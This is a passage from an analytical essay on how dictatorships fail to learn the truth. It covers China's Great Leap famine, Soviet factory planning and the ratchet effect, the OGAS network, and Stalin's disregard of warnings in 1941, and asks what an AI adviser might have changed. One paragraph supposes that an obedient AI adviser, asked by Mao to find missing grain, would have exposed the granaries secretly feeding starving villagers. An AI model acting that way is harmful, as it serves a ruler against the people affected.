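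A smaller harvest did not have to cause a famine. Meng and colleagues calculated that, after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, and that people needed 804 to stay alive. If these estimates are even roughly right, some villages had enough food while others starved.

They also found, surprisingly, that death rates across 19 provinces were higher where farms produced more food per head, but only in the famine years. Officials might have faked the harvest figures, so the researchers estimated production from weather, soil, land area and population instead. The pattern also held across 511 counties, where they measured the famine's severity by the number of people born in each year who were still alive in 1990. Greater enthusiasm for the Leap doesn't seem to explain it, because the more productive provinces were,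 if anything, less zealous.

Meng and colleagues blame the way the state set its grain quotas. Planners fixed each region's quota in advance, often using harvests from two or more years earlier, and aimed to take everything above what the villagers needed. Productive regions therefore had much larger quotas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone needs 200 kilograms of grain a year and harvests then fall by a fifth.

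| Kilograms per person | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 200 | 50 |
| Harvest after a fall of one fifth | 320 | 200 |
| Left after the quota | 120 | 150 |

People go hungry in both regions, but more so in the productive one. The regions have equal populations and their harvests still average 260 kilograms per person, so planners who knew the new figures could have fed everyone and had some grain left for the cities. Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this mechanism caused 32% to 43% of all famine deaths. It can operate without anyone lying if the planners' figures are out of date.

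Ambition may have led some officials to take more grain than others. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below them. According to an explanation quoted in *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011), alternates could still hope for promotion, but most full members had little left to gain because the Politburo was almost closed to anyone without a revolutionary record from before 1949. Kung and Chen found that alternates' excess procurement was about 3% higher and the death rate in their provinces about 1.11 per thousand higher. They concluded that rank explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

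That figure deserves little weight now. The American Political Science Review's editors warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea another way, by comparing leaders who ranked close to the line between full and alternate membership, and again found that rank affected how much grain they took. Career incentives probably mattered, but we don't have a reliable estimate of how much.

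Fan and colleagues asked whether the central government knew that people were starving. It decided how much grain left each province, and after 1958 provincial officials decided how much of the rest to return to hungry villages. If each level acted on what it knew, its decisions should show what it knew. The table gives the study's estimates of how each level responded for each tonne that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

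| Response per tonne of lost harvest | 1954 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in grain Beijing took out of the province | −0.28 | no clear change | no clear change | −0.12 |
| Change in grain returned to villages | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.05 |

In 1954, a year of severe floods, Beijing took much less grain from the provinces that had lost their crops. It made no such reduction in 1959 and 1960, although provincial officials were already sending more grain back to the villages. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the famine up to two years before Beijing acted on it.

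This test assumes, however, that Beijing would have taken less grain had it known. An indifferent government would have produced the same figures as an ignorant one. Alternatively, Beijing may have been slow to adjust because new rules in 1958 committed provinces to fixed deliveries based on 1957 levels and left them to manage the rest.

Fan and colleagues argue that the system was less rigid than Meng and colleagues claim. After the 1954 floods, Beijing cut the amount of grain it took from Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent in another 0.45 million, so quotas could change when Beijing knew about a problem. This is a fair point, but officials could report floods without harming their careers, while reporting a failed harvest in 1959 meant admitting that the Great Leap had failed.

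Adding these shares together would be a mistake, because the 61% is a share of lost grain and the 32% to 43% is a share of deaths. The causes also overlap. The state took too much grain partly because its quotas were outdated and partly because officials had lied, and the fall in the harvest that Li and Yang explain made those quotas so deadly. Meng and colleagues do regard Kung and Chen's result as complementary to theirs, and together the two would account for about half or 60% of the deaths, but that total relies on the doubtful 16.83%. Fan and colleagues do not estimate how many people died because of false reports, and it is hard to see how anyone could without knowing what Mao would have done with true ones.

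### What Mao knew

Several facts support the view that Mao was deceived. Local officials staged leaders' inspection tours of the countryside. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and the newspapers were full of reports of record harvests. The national statistics bureau had no local offices of its own. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them. A few reports of shortages did reach Beijing in 1959. Beijing told the officials concerned to find a solution, and several months later they reported that they had, although the famine had become worse.

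Fan and colleagues also argue from Mao's interests and behaviour. Peasants were his political base, and he knew famines had brought down dynasties. When he learned about Xinyang, he sent colleagues to investigate and asked his bodyguards to report on their home villages, which suggests he did not trust his colleagues to tell him the truth. He then reversed most of the policy.

Mao already knew that the harvest figures were inflated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, sent him an estimate that allowed for exaggeration and put the harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million in the worst case. The true figure was about 200 million. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, the boss discounts distorted reports correctly. Mao and Tan also discounted the reports they received, but they had no independent way to tell how exaggerated the reports were, and they probably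 wanted the harvest to be large.

Other historians hold Mao much more responsible. Bernstein describes his behaviour as wilfulness. By the end of 1958 Mao had learned what the Leap was doing to peasants, yet after Lushan he brought back the practices he had condemned. He voiced concern again in the spring of 1960 but did not press officials hard enough to stop the deaths. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) likewise concludes from Chinese state archives that the Leap's failure was evident early and that those in charge deliberately ignored it.

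*Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (Dikötter 2010) goes further, arguing that Mao received many reports of the horror and pushed for even more grain. At a secret meeting on 25 March 1959, he ordered the party to take up to a third of all the grain available. Dikötter quotes him as saying there that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. This quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the historian Anthony Garnaut has argued that Mao was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of industrial projects.

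The idea that local officials deceived the centre was also the government's own excuse. Meng and colleagues describe how, after the famine, the government blamed bad weather and corrupt bureaucrats and let peasants punish local leaders. This is a reason to be careful with official memoirs, though the excuse may still be true.

Wang (2022), in *Misjudgment and Persistence*, argues that the famine began with misjudgments based on inflated reports and worsened because Mao and the party kept the policy in place. This account fits the dates best. In 1958 Mao greatly overestimated the harvest. By December he knew that the Leap had killed people and roughly why. He may well not have known in the spring of 1960 that millions were dying, but by then he had purged the minister who complained about false figures, so much of his ignorance was his own doing. After Lushan the main problem was correction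 failure, because Peng had spoken up but nobody could make Mao stop.

### Famine and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that famines usually depend more on who can get food than on how much food there is, and the calorie figures in Meng and colleagues broadly support him. He later argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. He mainly compared China with India, which was also very poor but had no famine on this scale after independence. A free press and an opposition tell the government that people are starving and make it politically dangerous to do nothing. Sen noted that Mao came to accept part of this, telling assembled officials in 1962 that without democracy the leaders could not know what was happening below them.

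Critics reply that the claim depends on what counts as a famine. Droughts in Bihar in 1966–67 and Maharashtra in 1972–73 seem to have caused many extra deaths in democratic India. Sen accepted that India's press had done much less about ordinary hunger, which kills people steadily and rarely makes news. Famines have also become rare for other reasons. *The Ripple that Drowns?* (Ó Gráda, 2007) observes that public action, markets and food aid together now tend to limit deaths when crops fail, as in southern Africa in 2002 and Niger in 2005.

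China after 1961 also fits Sen's argument poorly, because it had no free press and no further famine. Meng and colleagues offer a likely reason, which is that the state took less of the harvest. Its share fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and stayed between 6% and 19% for the next twenty years. Output per head still dropped by 5% to 10% several times, but villages kept more of what they grew and could withstand the state's mistakes. A poorly informed government can apparently still prevent famine if it leaves people enough of their own food.

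Sen's claim may therefore be too strong as a rule, but his account of the press still helps show what an AI adviser could do. The adviser could warn rulers of a famine, as a free press does, but it could not make it politically dangerous for them to ignore the warning.

### What an AI adviser could have changed

An AI adviser with modern satellite images of China's fields could have shown Mao that the provinces were exaggerating the 1958 harvest. They reported more than twice the true figure, so even an estimate with an error of 20% would have exposed them. The adviser could also have told Mao to send for the real figures that Xue had asked his statisticians to keep. Mao had grown up on a farm, so he should not have needed satellite images to doubt the claim of 45 kilograms of rice per square metre. China has since built automated monitoring to bypass its local officials.

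When villages delivered less grain than the reports promised, either the grain did not exist or the peasants were hiding it. The government ran campaigns against hiding. An AI adviser with good estimates of the harvest could also have shown that there was little to hide. It could have updated the quotas each autumn, which would have removed much of the mechanism that Meng and colleagues describe. These updates might have been its most valuable contribution, because Mao could have accepted new quotas without admitting that the Leap was wrong.

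The best time for the adviser to speak would have been the winter of 1958–59, before most of the deaths. Mao was already complaining about abuses, but his vice-premier had just told him that the harvest was at least 375 million tonnes. If a source he trusted had told him it was 200 million, he might have kept more land under grain and cancelled the exports.

After Lushan, an AI adviser would have had a much worse chance of persuading Mao, though not a hopeless one. Mao could see Peng's letter as a challenge because Peng was a marshal with a following in the army. A private report from a machine would not have posed that threat. Mao also turned to his bodyguards for information, which showed that he valued informants with no political stake, and he changed course within months of learning about the deaths in Xinyang. If the adviser had shown him those deaths in November 1959, he might have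 changed course a year earlier and prevented many of the ten million deaths of 1960.

But in November 1959 a retreat would have proved Peng right, only months after Mao had purged him. It also would not have been enough for Mao to know the truth privately. As long as he was punishing rightists, officials had good reason to keep taking grain from starving villages, and only a public end to the campaign would have changed that. An adviser could have explained this to him, but Mao had understood it himself in late 1958, as Bernstein's account shows, and he restarted the campaign anyway.

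An obedient adviser could also have made the famine worse. Provincial officials secretly fed some of the starving from local granaries and misreported their stocks to hide it from Beijing. The amounts were small relative to the need, but the food reached villages that Beijing was doing nothing to help. If Mao had asked the adviser to find the missing grain, it would have identified those granaries.

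## Soviet factory plans and the proposal to run them by computer

Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests during the Great Leap. Soviet factory managers exaggerated their output too, and also hid how much their factories could make. From the late 1920s until its collapse in 1991, the Soviet state owned almost all industry. Gosplan, the planning office in Moscow, and the ministries told factories what to produce, though Gosplan knew much less about each factory than its director did. In the 1960s some Soviet scientists thought a national computer network would solve this problem, and AI has revived a version of that hope.

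### Why a good year was bad for the manager

Planners usually set a factory's target by adding something to last year's output. Russians called this planning "from the achieved level", according to Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of research in Stalin's archives. Past output is good evidence of what a factory can do, but the method gives the manager a reason to do less. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, studied a manager who weighs a bigger reward now against tougher targets later. The resulting tendency to hold back output is what economists call the ratchet effect.

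Suppose a factory can make 100 units a year and its first target is 80. The manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above the target, and next year's target equals this year's output.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works flat out: output | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Works flat out: bonus | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Holds back: output | 80 | 80 | 100 | 260 |
| Holds back: bonus | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

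Both managers earn 20 in bonuses, but one of them does 40 fewer units of work. Each bonus is the difference between that year's output and the previous year's, so the years in between cancel out when the bonuses are added up. As long as a manager never misses a target, his total bonus depends only on his first target and his final year's output.

Impatience weakens the effect a little, because 20 now is worth more than 20 in two years. If the manager expects to stay indefinitely and discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, and planners raise the target by a fraction *λ* of any excess, then an extra unit this year is really worth

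bonus × *r* / (*r* + *λ*)

With *r* at 10% and *λ* at 1, as in the table, a bonus of one rouble is worth about 9 kopecks to him. If planners raise the target by only half the excess, it is worth about 17 kopecks. A manager who expects to move on next year has the opposite incentive, because he can work flat out, collect the bonus and leave the higher target to his successor.

A manager could not hold back too much, because falling one percentage point short of the target in a month could cost a director a bonus worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary (Harrison 2010, *Forging Success*). The safest result was just over 100%. Even managers who invented their figures mostly stopped there. In 16 cases of false reporting where Harrison could find the claimed result, the lowest was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. These managers could have claimed larger bonuses by inventing more, though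 a bigger lie would have been easier to catch.

Managers also asked for more supplies than they needed, partly because deliveries were unreliable. Gregory and Harrison quote a minister of heavy industry asking how his enterprises had met their plans in full with half the supplies they requested. An official who had checked replied that they had reached 102% of the plan with 40% of the supplies, and 103% with the same share the year before. When the first vehicles came off a new assembly line in 1933, the producer asked to keep the whole year's output.

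Planners knew the requests were inflated but not by how much, so they guessed. One supply official described giving 100 units to one branch and 90 to another, then reversing the amounts the next quarter to see what happened. The results may have been a better guide than the paperwork.

### Fraud that the authorities forgave

Harrison studied records of 59 trials from a crackdown in 1946–47 and 88 cases that the party's own investigators considered proven between 1943 and 1962. Where he could measure the fraud, it averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. Somebody had caught these frauds and thought them worth recording, so ordinary cheating was probably much smaller. Former Soviet officials told interviewers that small deceptions were common but large ones were dangerous.

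The frauds usually needed accomplices. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its August plan, but it did not meet the plan until 15 September. By the end of September it was 44% short of that month's plan. The provincial party secretary found out and told the director to catch up quietly. The factory reported success on 2 October, two weeks before it met the September plan, and won third prize in a national competition. Its workers knew it did not deserve the prize, and their grumbling probably exposed the scheme.

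City leaders in the same region accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plumbing or heating, and some had no roofs. Farms near Moscow bought butter from shops and sold it back to the state at a loss, so that the same butter counted twice towards the plan.

Outside the crackdowns, the party rarely did much about fraud. Four out of five party cases ended in a transfer to another job or a lighter penalty, and Harrison found no link between the penalty and the size of the fraud. Better information would therefore have changed less than one might expect. Penalties were light partly because experienced managers were scarce and local party leaders also wanted the plan to look successful. Investigators also had trouble telling managers who broke rules to enrich themselves from those who broke them to keep the factory running.

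Some of the plans were also impossible. In December 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, launched a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965, which required meat deliveries to rise from 8 million tonnes a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised very large increases, and Khrushchev praised him publicly. The province slaughtered livestock on a large scale and counted some deliveries twice. The scheme collapsed, and Larionov shot himself. Harrison argues that more honest compliance would have been worse, because it would have meant killing even more of the herd. An AI adviser that only exposed the false deliveries would have pushed officials to kill more animals. To prevent that, it would also have needed to persuade Khrushchev to drop the target.

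The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze has modelled how such lies build up over time. His paper, *The Dictator's Dilemma*, shares its main title with Wintrobe's. In the model, a ruler corrects policy in proportion to the problem he sees, which is the true problem minus what his advisers conceal. If output is 10 units below plan and they conceal 8, he corrects for a shortfall of 2. He keeps correcting until the visible shortfall disappears, so the true one settles near the size of the lie. Putkaradze assumes in most of the paper that the lie never shrinks, because an adviser who told the truth would have to explain his earlier reports. Things then get steadily worse while the ruler thinks he is doing reasonably well.

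Putkaradze compared the model with the gap between official Soviet grain figures and Western estimates for 1928 to 1940. The model follows the gap fairly well, but this is weak evidence because he had fitted several of its parameters to the same figures. The comparison also covers harvests, not factories. Harrison's cases came in three waves, which peaked during the war, near the end of Stalin's rule and in 1960, and they fell to almost nothing after each. This doesn't fit the idea that lies only grow. Real deceptions seem to collapse now and then, when shortages in the shops become too obvious to hide.

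### Glushkov's network

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, worked from 1962 on a plan for a national computer network called OGAS, a Russian abbreviation for an all-state automated system of economic management. It would have had a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, connected by telephone lines. Planners would have seen changes in production and stocks almost as they happened. Glushkov had warned that, without such a reform, planning would occupy the entire adult population by 1980.

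He also wanted electronic payments to replace cash, but dropped the idea after a senior colleague advised him that it would cause too much controversy. The rest of his proposal was still very controversial, and the Central Statistical Administration, which already collected the country's economic data, resisted a rival system. In 1965 the government chose a cheaper reform that gave factories somewhat more independence and judged them more by sales and profit.

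The Politburo considered OGAS on 1 October 1970. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the premier, were away. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, spoke against OGAS. He said he had seen computers control lights and music on a poultry farm to make the hens lay more eggs, and he suggested that such uses were enough for now. The Politburo approved more computers for individual factories and ministries but not the network to connect them. Ministries then built separate systems, many of which could not exchange data.

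The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames competition inside the Soviet state for the network's failure. Peters writes that Garbuzov feared the network would strengthen the statistical administration and weaken his own ministry. He contrasts this with ARPANET, the American predecessor of the internet, which grew out of government money and cooperation between researchers. He argues that Soviet ministries behaved more like rival companies than the Americans did.

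Others give more weight to cost and technology. Glushkov himself estimated that the project would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years, Soviet computers were often incompatible, and the telephone lines were poor. Reform-minded economists thought better prices would achieve more for less money. The Soviet military did build computer networks for air defence, so the technology could work, but those networks served a much narrower purpose. Slava Gerovitch, another historian, stresses that the agencies that would have had to share information drew power from controlling it.

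Peters's and Gerovitch's explanations fit together well and match how factory managers behaved. A ministry that let Moscow see its stocks would have lost the same advantage as a manager who revealed his factory's capacity. The comparison with ARPANET is less helpful, because ARPANET connected researchers and was not designed to run an economy. No country has built anything like OGAS on a national scale, so the causes of its failure may not be particularly Soviet.

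### What more computing would have solved

Planners needed a consistent plan, one in which each factory's inputs are another factory's outputs. Take an economy with only steel and coal. Each tonne of steel uses 0.5 tonnes of coal, each tonne of coal uses 0.1 tonnes of steel, and the country wants 90 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal left over for other purposes. The plan has to satisfy

steel = 90 + 0.1 × coal

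coal = 50 + 0.5 × steel

The answer is 100 tonnes of each. With two products anyone can do this on paper, but a common estimate put the number of Soviet products at about 12 million. Solving 12 million such equations by the standard method takes roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The BESM-6, one of the best Soviet computers of 1970, performed about a million operations a second and would have needed more than 30 million years. One of today's largest supercomputers could do it in about twenty minutes. Most products use only a few others, so shortcuts would reduce both times considerably. Choosing the best plan is harder than finding a consistent one, but computing power is no longer the main obstacle.

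Now suppose the steelworks reports that it needs 0.6 tonnes of coal for each tonne of steel. The computer solves the new equations just as accurately and orders about 111 tonnes of coal and 101 tonnes of steel. The plan is consistent, but about 10 tonnes of the coal end up in the steelworks' hidden stocks, and a faster computer would only produce the same plan sooner.

This distinction also appears in an older debate about whether socialism could work. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners without market prices could not calculate which uses of their resources were worthwhile. Friedrich Hayek put more weight on knowledge scattered among millions of people, much of it changing every day. Gregory and Harrison found much support for Hayek in the archives. In the 1930s Stalin and the Politburo recorded between 2,300 and 3,500 decisions a year, some about vegetable prices and where to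 put monuments. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, revived the debate in 2016 when he predicted that big data would give planning a larger role. AI strengthens Ma's case on calculation, but much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind belongs to people who may gain by withholding it.

### Watching the machines instead of asking the manager

The best argument for AI is that it could do without many of the managers' reports. A system connected to electricity meters, machine logs and warehouse cameras would have shown that the tank factory was still finishing September's tanks in October. Satellite images would have shown the extra land that one Uzbek cotton farm left out of its accounts to raise its reported yields. Stalin had tried something similar with people. Gregory and Harrison describe his bargain with the planning board, the auditors and the secret police, who were to give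 him honest information and in return would not be held responsible for production results. But they could check only occasionally, and the secret police exaggerated dangers to get more resources. An AI that checked constantly and had no department to protect would do this job much better.

People can distort sensor readings, as Chinese officials have done with air-quality monitors, but even accurate readings are a poor measure of a factory's capacity. A camera can show that a lathe is idle, but it can't easily show whether a lathe running at 80% is held back by poor steel or by an operator who has learned not to hurry. Much of a factory's capacity also consists of improvements that nobody has made yet. If a manager expects a better method to bring a higher target, he may never look for one, which leaves sensors nothing to detect.

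An AI could also design better rewards, though Soviet planners had already made some progress on this without one. Under a scheme from the 1970s, the manager chose his own target and was paid according to both the target and the result. Suppose the planners suggest a target of 80. The manager earns 0.6 for each unit he adds to that target and 0.3 for each unit he makes beyond the target he chose, but loses 0.9 for each unit he falls short of it. If he expects to make 100, he earns the most by choosing 100 as his target.

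| Target he chooses | Reward for the target | Adjustment for making 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| 100 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 120 | 24 | −18 | 6 |

So planners can get a manager to reveal his capacity once. The problem is that the next year they can use his answer to set the suggested target at 100. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole showed in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983) that the ratchet returns under this scheme too.

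A more promising idea is to base each factory's target on the output of similar factories, not on its own past output, so that working harder does not raise the manager's own target. An AI could make the comparisons much fairer by allowing for older machines or worse ore. The scheme works only if there are enough similar factories and their managers do not agree to hold down output together. Harrison's party cases involved an average of five offenders each, so Soviet officials knew how to collude, though coordinating hundreds of factories would be harder.

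### Could a ruler promise not to raise the target?

The simplest cure is for the ruler to promise not to raise the target. If he fixes it at 80 for three years, a manager who makes 100 every year earns 60 in bonuses instead of 20, and the country gets all 300 units. But after the first year the ruler knows the factory can make 100. If he broke his promise and raised the target to 100, he would save 40 in bonuses and still get the output.

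Let *p* be the chance, in the manager's opinion, that the ruler will keep his word, and let *c* be the cost to the manager of each unit of extra work. If he works flat out from the start, he can expect 20 + 40*p* − 60*c*, assuming that he has to meet the higher target if the ruler breaks the promise. If he holds back until the third year, he gets 20 − 20*c*. Working flat out is better only when

*p* > *c*

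If half the bonus would be just enough to make the extra work worthwhile, he will do it only if he thinks the ruler is more likely than not to keep the promise.

Freixas and colleagues studied a planner who makes no such promise and does not know whether a factory is efficient or inefficient. The planner would always do better by committing in advance, since he could at worst commit to what he would have done anyway. Without commitment, he may have to pay an unusually large first-year bonus to get an efficient factory to reveal its efficiency, or accept that it will keep hiding it. In some cases his best policy makes inefficient factories stop producing in the first year, because efficient ones then can't pass as inefficient by imitating them.

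They suggest several reasons why planners don't commit. The planner can change the rules whenever he likes, and his successor may not feel bound by them. A binding promise also has to specify in advance how the planner will respond to everything he might learn. This counts against the AI with sensors, because the more it can observe about a factory, the more a promise has to cover and the more tempting opportunities the ruler has to adjust the target.

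Soviet managers had little reason to believe such promises. In Stalin's time any superior could change a plan, and some enterprises went years without a final one. At the end of 1932 Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, cancelled central supply plans for equipment in several industries and told producers and customers to make their own arrangements. Buyers placed hugely inflated orders, suppliers did not know whom to serve first, and by spring the Politburo had arranged the dismissal of the most radical reformers. Gregory and Harrison conclude that managers saw little point in finding savings that their superiors could take away at any time. After Stalin, the party leadership could restrain and even remove its leader, but it still could not bind itself to keep its promises to factories.

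Rising targets do not always produce a ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used nine annual surveys of managers between 2011 and 2019. Good performance led to higher targets, but managers then found the new targets easier to meet, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The result was clearer where long-term commitments were credible. Some of these managers may simply have had reason to trust their employers.

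An AI adviser could do little more to hold a ruler to this promise than to hold him to a promise not to seize investors' factories. It could warn a patient ruler that if he cheats one manager, thousands of others will learn to hide their capacity. But he could still order it to recalculate the targets in a war or a budget crisis, when he most needs the extra output.

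## Rulers who overruled good advice: Stalin in 1941 and Erdoğan on interest rates

Soviet planners went wrong partly because factory managers hid facts from them. Joseph Stalin, by contrast, had most of the facts he needed about Germany's plan to invade the Soviet Union in the spring of 1941, but he still thought he could put off war until 1942. In 2021 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Turkey, pushed his central bank to cut interest rates while inflation was above 19%, against standard economic advice. Both men overruled people who turned out to be right, Stalin because he distrusted those who warned him and Erdoğan because he had his own theory of what interest rates do.

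### The warnings before 22 June 1941

Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939. When Germany broke it on 22 June 1941, its aircraft destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground, and its armies surrounded hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops near the border. Steury (2006), reviewing David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, reports that by one count Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings of the attack. Murphy, a retired CIA officer, worked from published collections of Soviet intelligence documents.

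The warnings came from Soviet agents across Europe and in Japan, from Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt, and even from the German ambassador in Moscow. Some were exact. Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015) reproduces the recollections of a Soviet foreign intelligence officer, who says that on 16 June the Berlin station reported Hitler's final decision to attack on 22 June. The report went immediately to the Soviet leadership, and Stalin summoned the officer and his superior to see him the next day.

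Other warnings gave the wrong date. Several named 15 June or the days just after it, according to a history reposted on Weapons and Warfare, so by the time the correct date arrived, Stalin had already seen predicted invasions fail to happen. Some of the wrong dates may have been right when the agents sent them, because Hitler originally wanted preparations finished by 15 May and then postponed the attack.

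Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the secret police, passed on his agents' reports right up to the invasion. Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's views. In 1965 he admitted, "I distorted intelligence to please Stalin because I feared him." Golikov had taken over in 1940 from Ivan Proskurov, who insisted on telling Stalin the truth and whom the regime shot in October 1941. In a report of 20 March 1941, Golikov set out several ways in which Germany might attack, but concluded that it would probably do so only after defeating Britain or making peace with it. He dismissed talk of war that spring as disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence. HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew*, another review of Murphy's book, describes him dismissing other warnings in the same way.

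Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the secret police, also combined accurate facts with a comforting conclusion. On 2 June he gave Stalin a detailed account of the German forces near the border, then added that if Germany wanted war, it would probably come to an agreement with Britain first. Anderson (2000), reviewing Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*, notes that many of the reports Stalin received followed this pattern. Such reports were safe to write because the official could point to the troop details if Germany attacked and to his agreement with Stalin if it did not.

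### Why Stalin suspected a trick

Stalin believed that Hitler would not attack him before finishing the war with Britain, since that would mean fighting on two fronts. He also knew that Germany was short of supplies and was getting some from the Soviet Union, so he thought Hitler had more to gain from demanding extra deliveries than from invading. If Hitler did decide to attack, Stalin expected an ultimatum first, which would give him time to negotiate or mobilize.

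German deception encouraged these beliefs. In Russian publications, Murphy found two letters in which Hitler supposedly told Stalin that German troops were in the east to escape British bombing and to hide preparations for invading Britain. The letters also gave Hitler's word of honour that he would not attack. They may not be genuine, though Steury thinks they are hard to dismiss.

Britain was deceiving Stalin too. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew there in May 1941 hoping to arrange a peace. According to *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (Roberts 2018), British officials then spread rumours that he wanted an alliance against the Soviet Union. They were trying to draw Stalin into the war, as he suspected. When they later warned him honestly, he did not believe them.

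An example with invented numbers shows how far this suspicion could reasonably take him. Suppose Stalin put the chance of a June attack at 20%. If an attack was coming, he had a 90% chance of receiving a particular warning. If no attack was coming, he thought he still had an 80% chance of receiving it, because the British wanted to frighten him. After that warning, he should put the chance of an attack at

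(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 22%

One warning would hardly have changed Stalin's mind, but independent warnings add up, even for somebody this suspicious. Twelve would have raised his estimate of the chance of an attack to just above 50%, and 87 would have raised it above 99%. To stay calm after 87 warnings, he had to believe that most of them repeated a single lie and so together counted for little more than one.

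By Steury's account, once Stalin was convinced that someone was plotting to deceive him, he seems to have taken any ambiguity or hidden motive in a new report as a sign that the plot was even bigger. Uri Bar-Joseph, who studies intelligence failures, finds this hard to call rational. In *Response to Geoffrey Roberts* (2018), he asks what kind of person would believe that hundreds of previously reliable spies had all become tools of British intelligence.

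### Bad reports or bad judgment

Murphy's documents suggest that Stalin's intelligence services did their job and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them. Gorodetsky thinks the reports were much more ambiguous and tended to confirm quite rational assumptions. They disagree less about blame, because Gorodetsky also holds Stalin responsible for the fear that made his officials flatter him. Steury sides with Murphy overall but thinks he counts too many events as warnings, such as German troop movements in July 1940, which did not have to mean an attack.

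Stalin received plenty of reports that did not pass through Golikov and failed to act on them, which suggests that Golikov's filtering was not the main problem. On one report from a source in the German air force, Stalin wrote that the man was a disinformer and added an obscenity about his mother. Roberts points out that Stalin disliked such reports but did not stop them from coming.

The behaviour of Stalin's generals is better evidence that he misjudged the situation. Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, and Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, also wanted to avoid war until 1942. Yet according to Bar-Joseph, they considered war highly likely and from May onwards asked for permission to prepare the army. Stalin refused most of their requests. Some of this comes from Zhukov's memoirs, and he had good reason to present himself as having been right, because his army was caught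 unprepared. But the requests suggest that people who saw much of the same evidence could reach a better conclusion.

Golikov's distortions still mattered because they presented Stalin's own opinion to him as if it were an expert's, which is the danger in Prendergast's model of yes-men. Stalin had also damaged the intelligence services. According to the University of Cambridge's description of his research, the historian Jonathan Haslam blames their weaknesses on the killing of intelligence staff in the late 1930s and on backward technology, especially in codebreaking. Stalin's failure was mainly one of judgment, made worse by an information failure of his own making. Historians may have a similar debate about Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022, with far fewer documents to settle it.

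Hitler had much worse intelligence than Stalin. In 1942 he told Marshal Mannerheim, Finland's military leader, that he had had no idea how many tanks the Soviet Union possessed. He said that German forces had already destroyed more than 34,000, and that he would have invaded even if he had known. He was speaking to an ally in the middle of the war and may not have meant it, but if he did, an accurate count would not have prevented his mistake.

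### Whether Stalin would have believed a machine

An AI adviser would have had no country or career to protect, so Stalin could not have accused it of working for Churchill. He could still have said the British had fooled it, because most of its information would have come from the spies he distrusted. A good record might not have helped, since many of those spies had good records too.

The adviser's best chance of convincing Stalin would have been to leave out the spies' reports, because what Soviet troops could see for themselves already made a strong case for danger. Close to four million enemy soldiers were gathering along the border, and German planes had made hundreds of reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory. Stalin had ordered his troops not to shoot the planes down.

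Seeing through the German deception would have been harder, because the Germans gave false explanations for the troops rather than denying they were there. The adviser could have shown that one explanation, that the army was preparing to invade Britain, was weak, since that would not require hundreds of flights over the Soviet Union. But it could not have ruled out an ultimatum so easily. A ruler who plans only to threaten his neighbour also masses troops on the border, and the threat works only if he seems ready to invade. The adviser would probably have told Stalin that an attack was likely but not certain.

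It could then have asked how likely an attack had to be before an alert was worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance of an attack, *C* the cost of going on alert, including the risk of provoking Hitler, and *L* the loss that an alert would prevent if he attacked. An alert makes sense if

*p* > *C* / *L*

Roberts thinks Stalin greatly underestimated *L*. The Soviet high command expected its forces at the frontier to hold the Germans while the rest of the army prepared huge counter-offensives, so Stalin thought he could risk being wrong about the date. If *C* is 10, he should go on alert when the chance of an attack is above 67% if *L* is 15, but above only 5% if *L* is 200.

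This might have been the adviser's most useful contribution, because Stalin's generals made the same mistake about *L* and could not correct him. The evidence was available, since Germany had defeated France in six weeks the year before. The argument also required less trust, because Stalin could have gone on believing that most of the warnings were British tricks as long as he accepted that a surprise attack would be ruinous.

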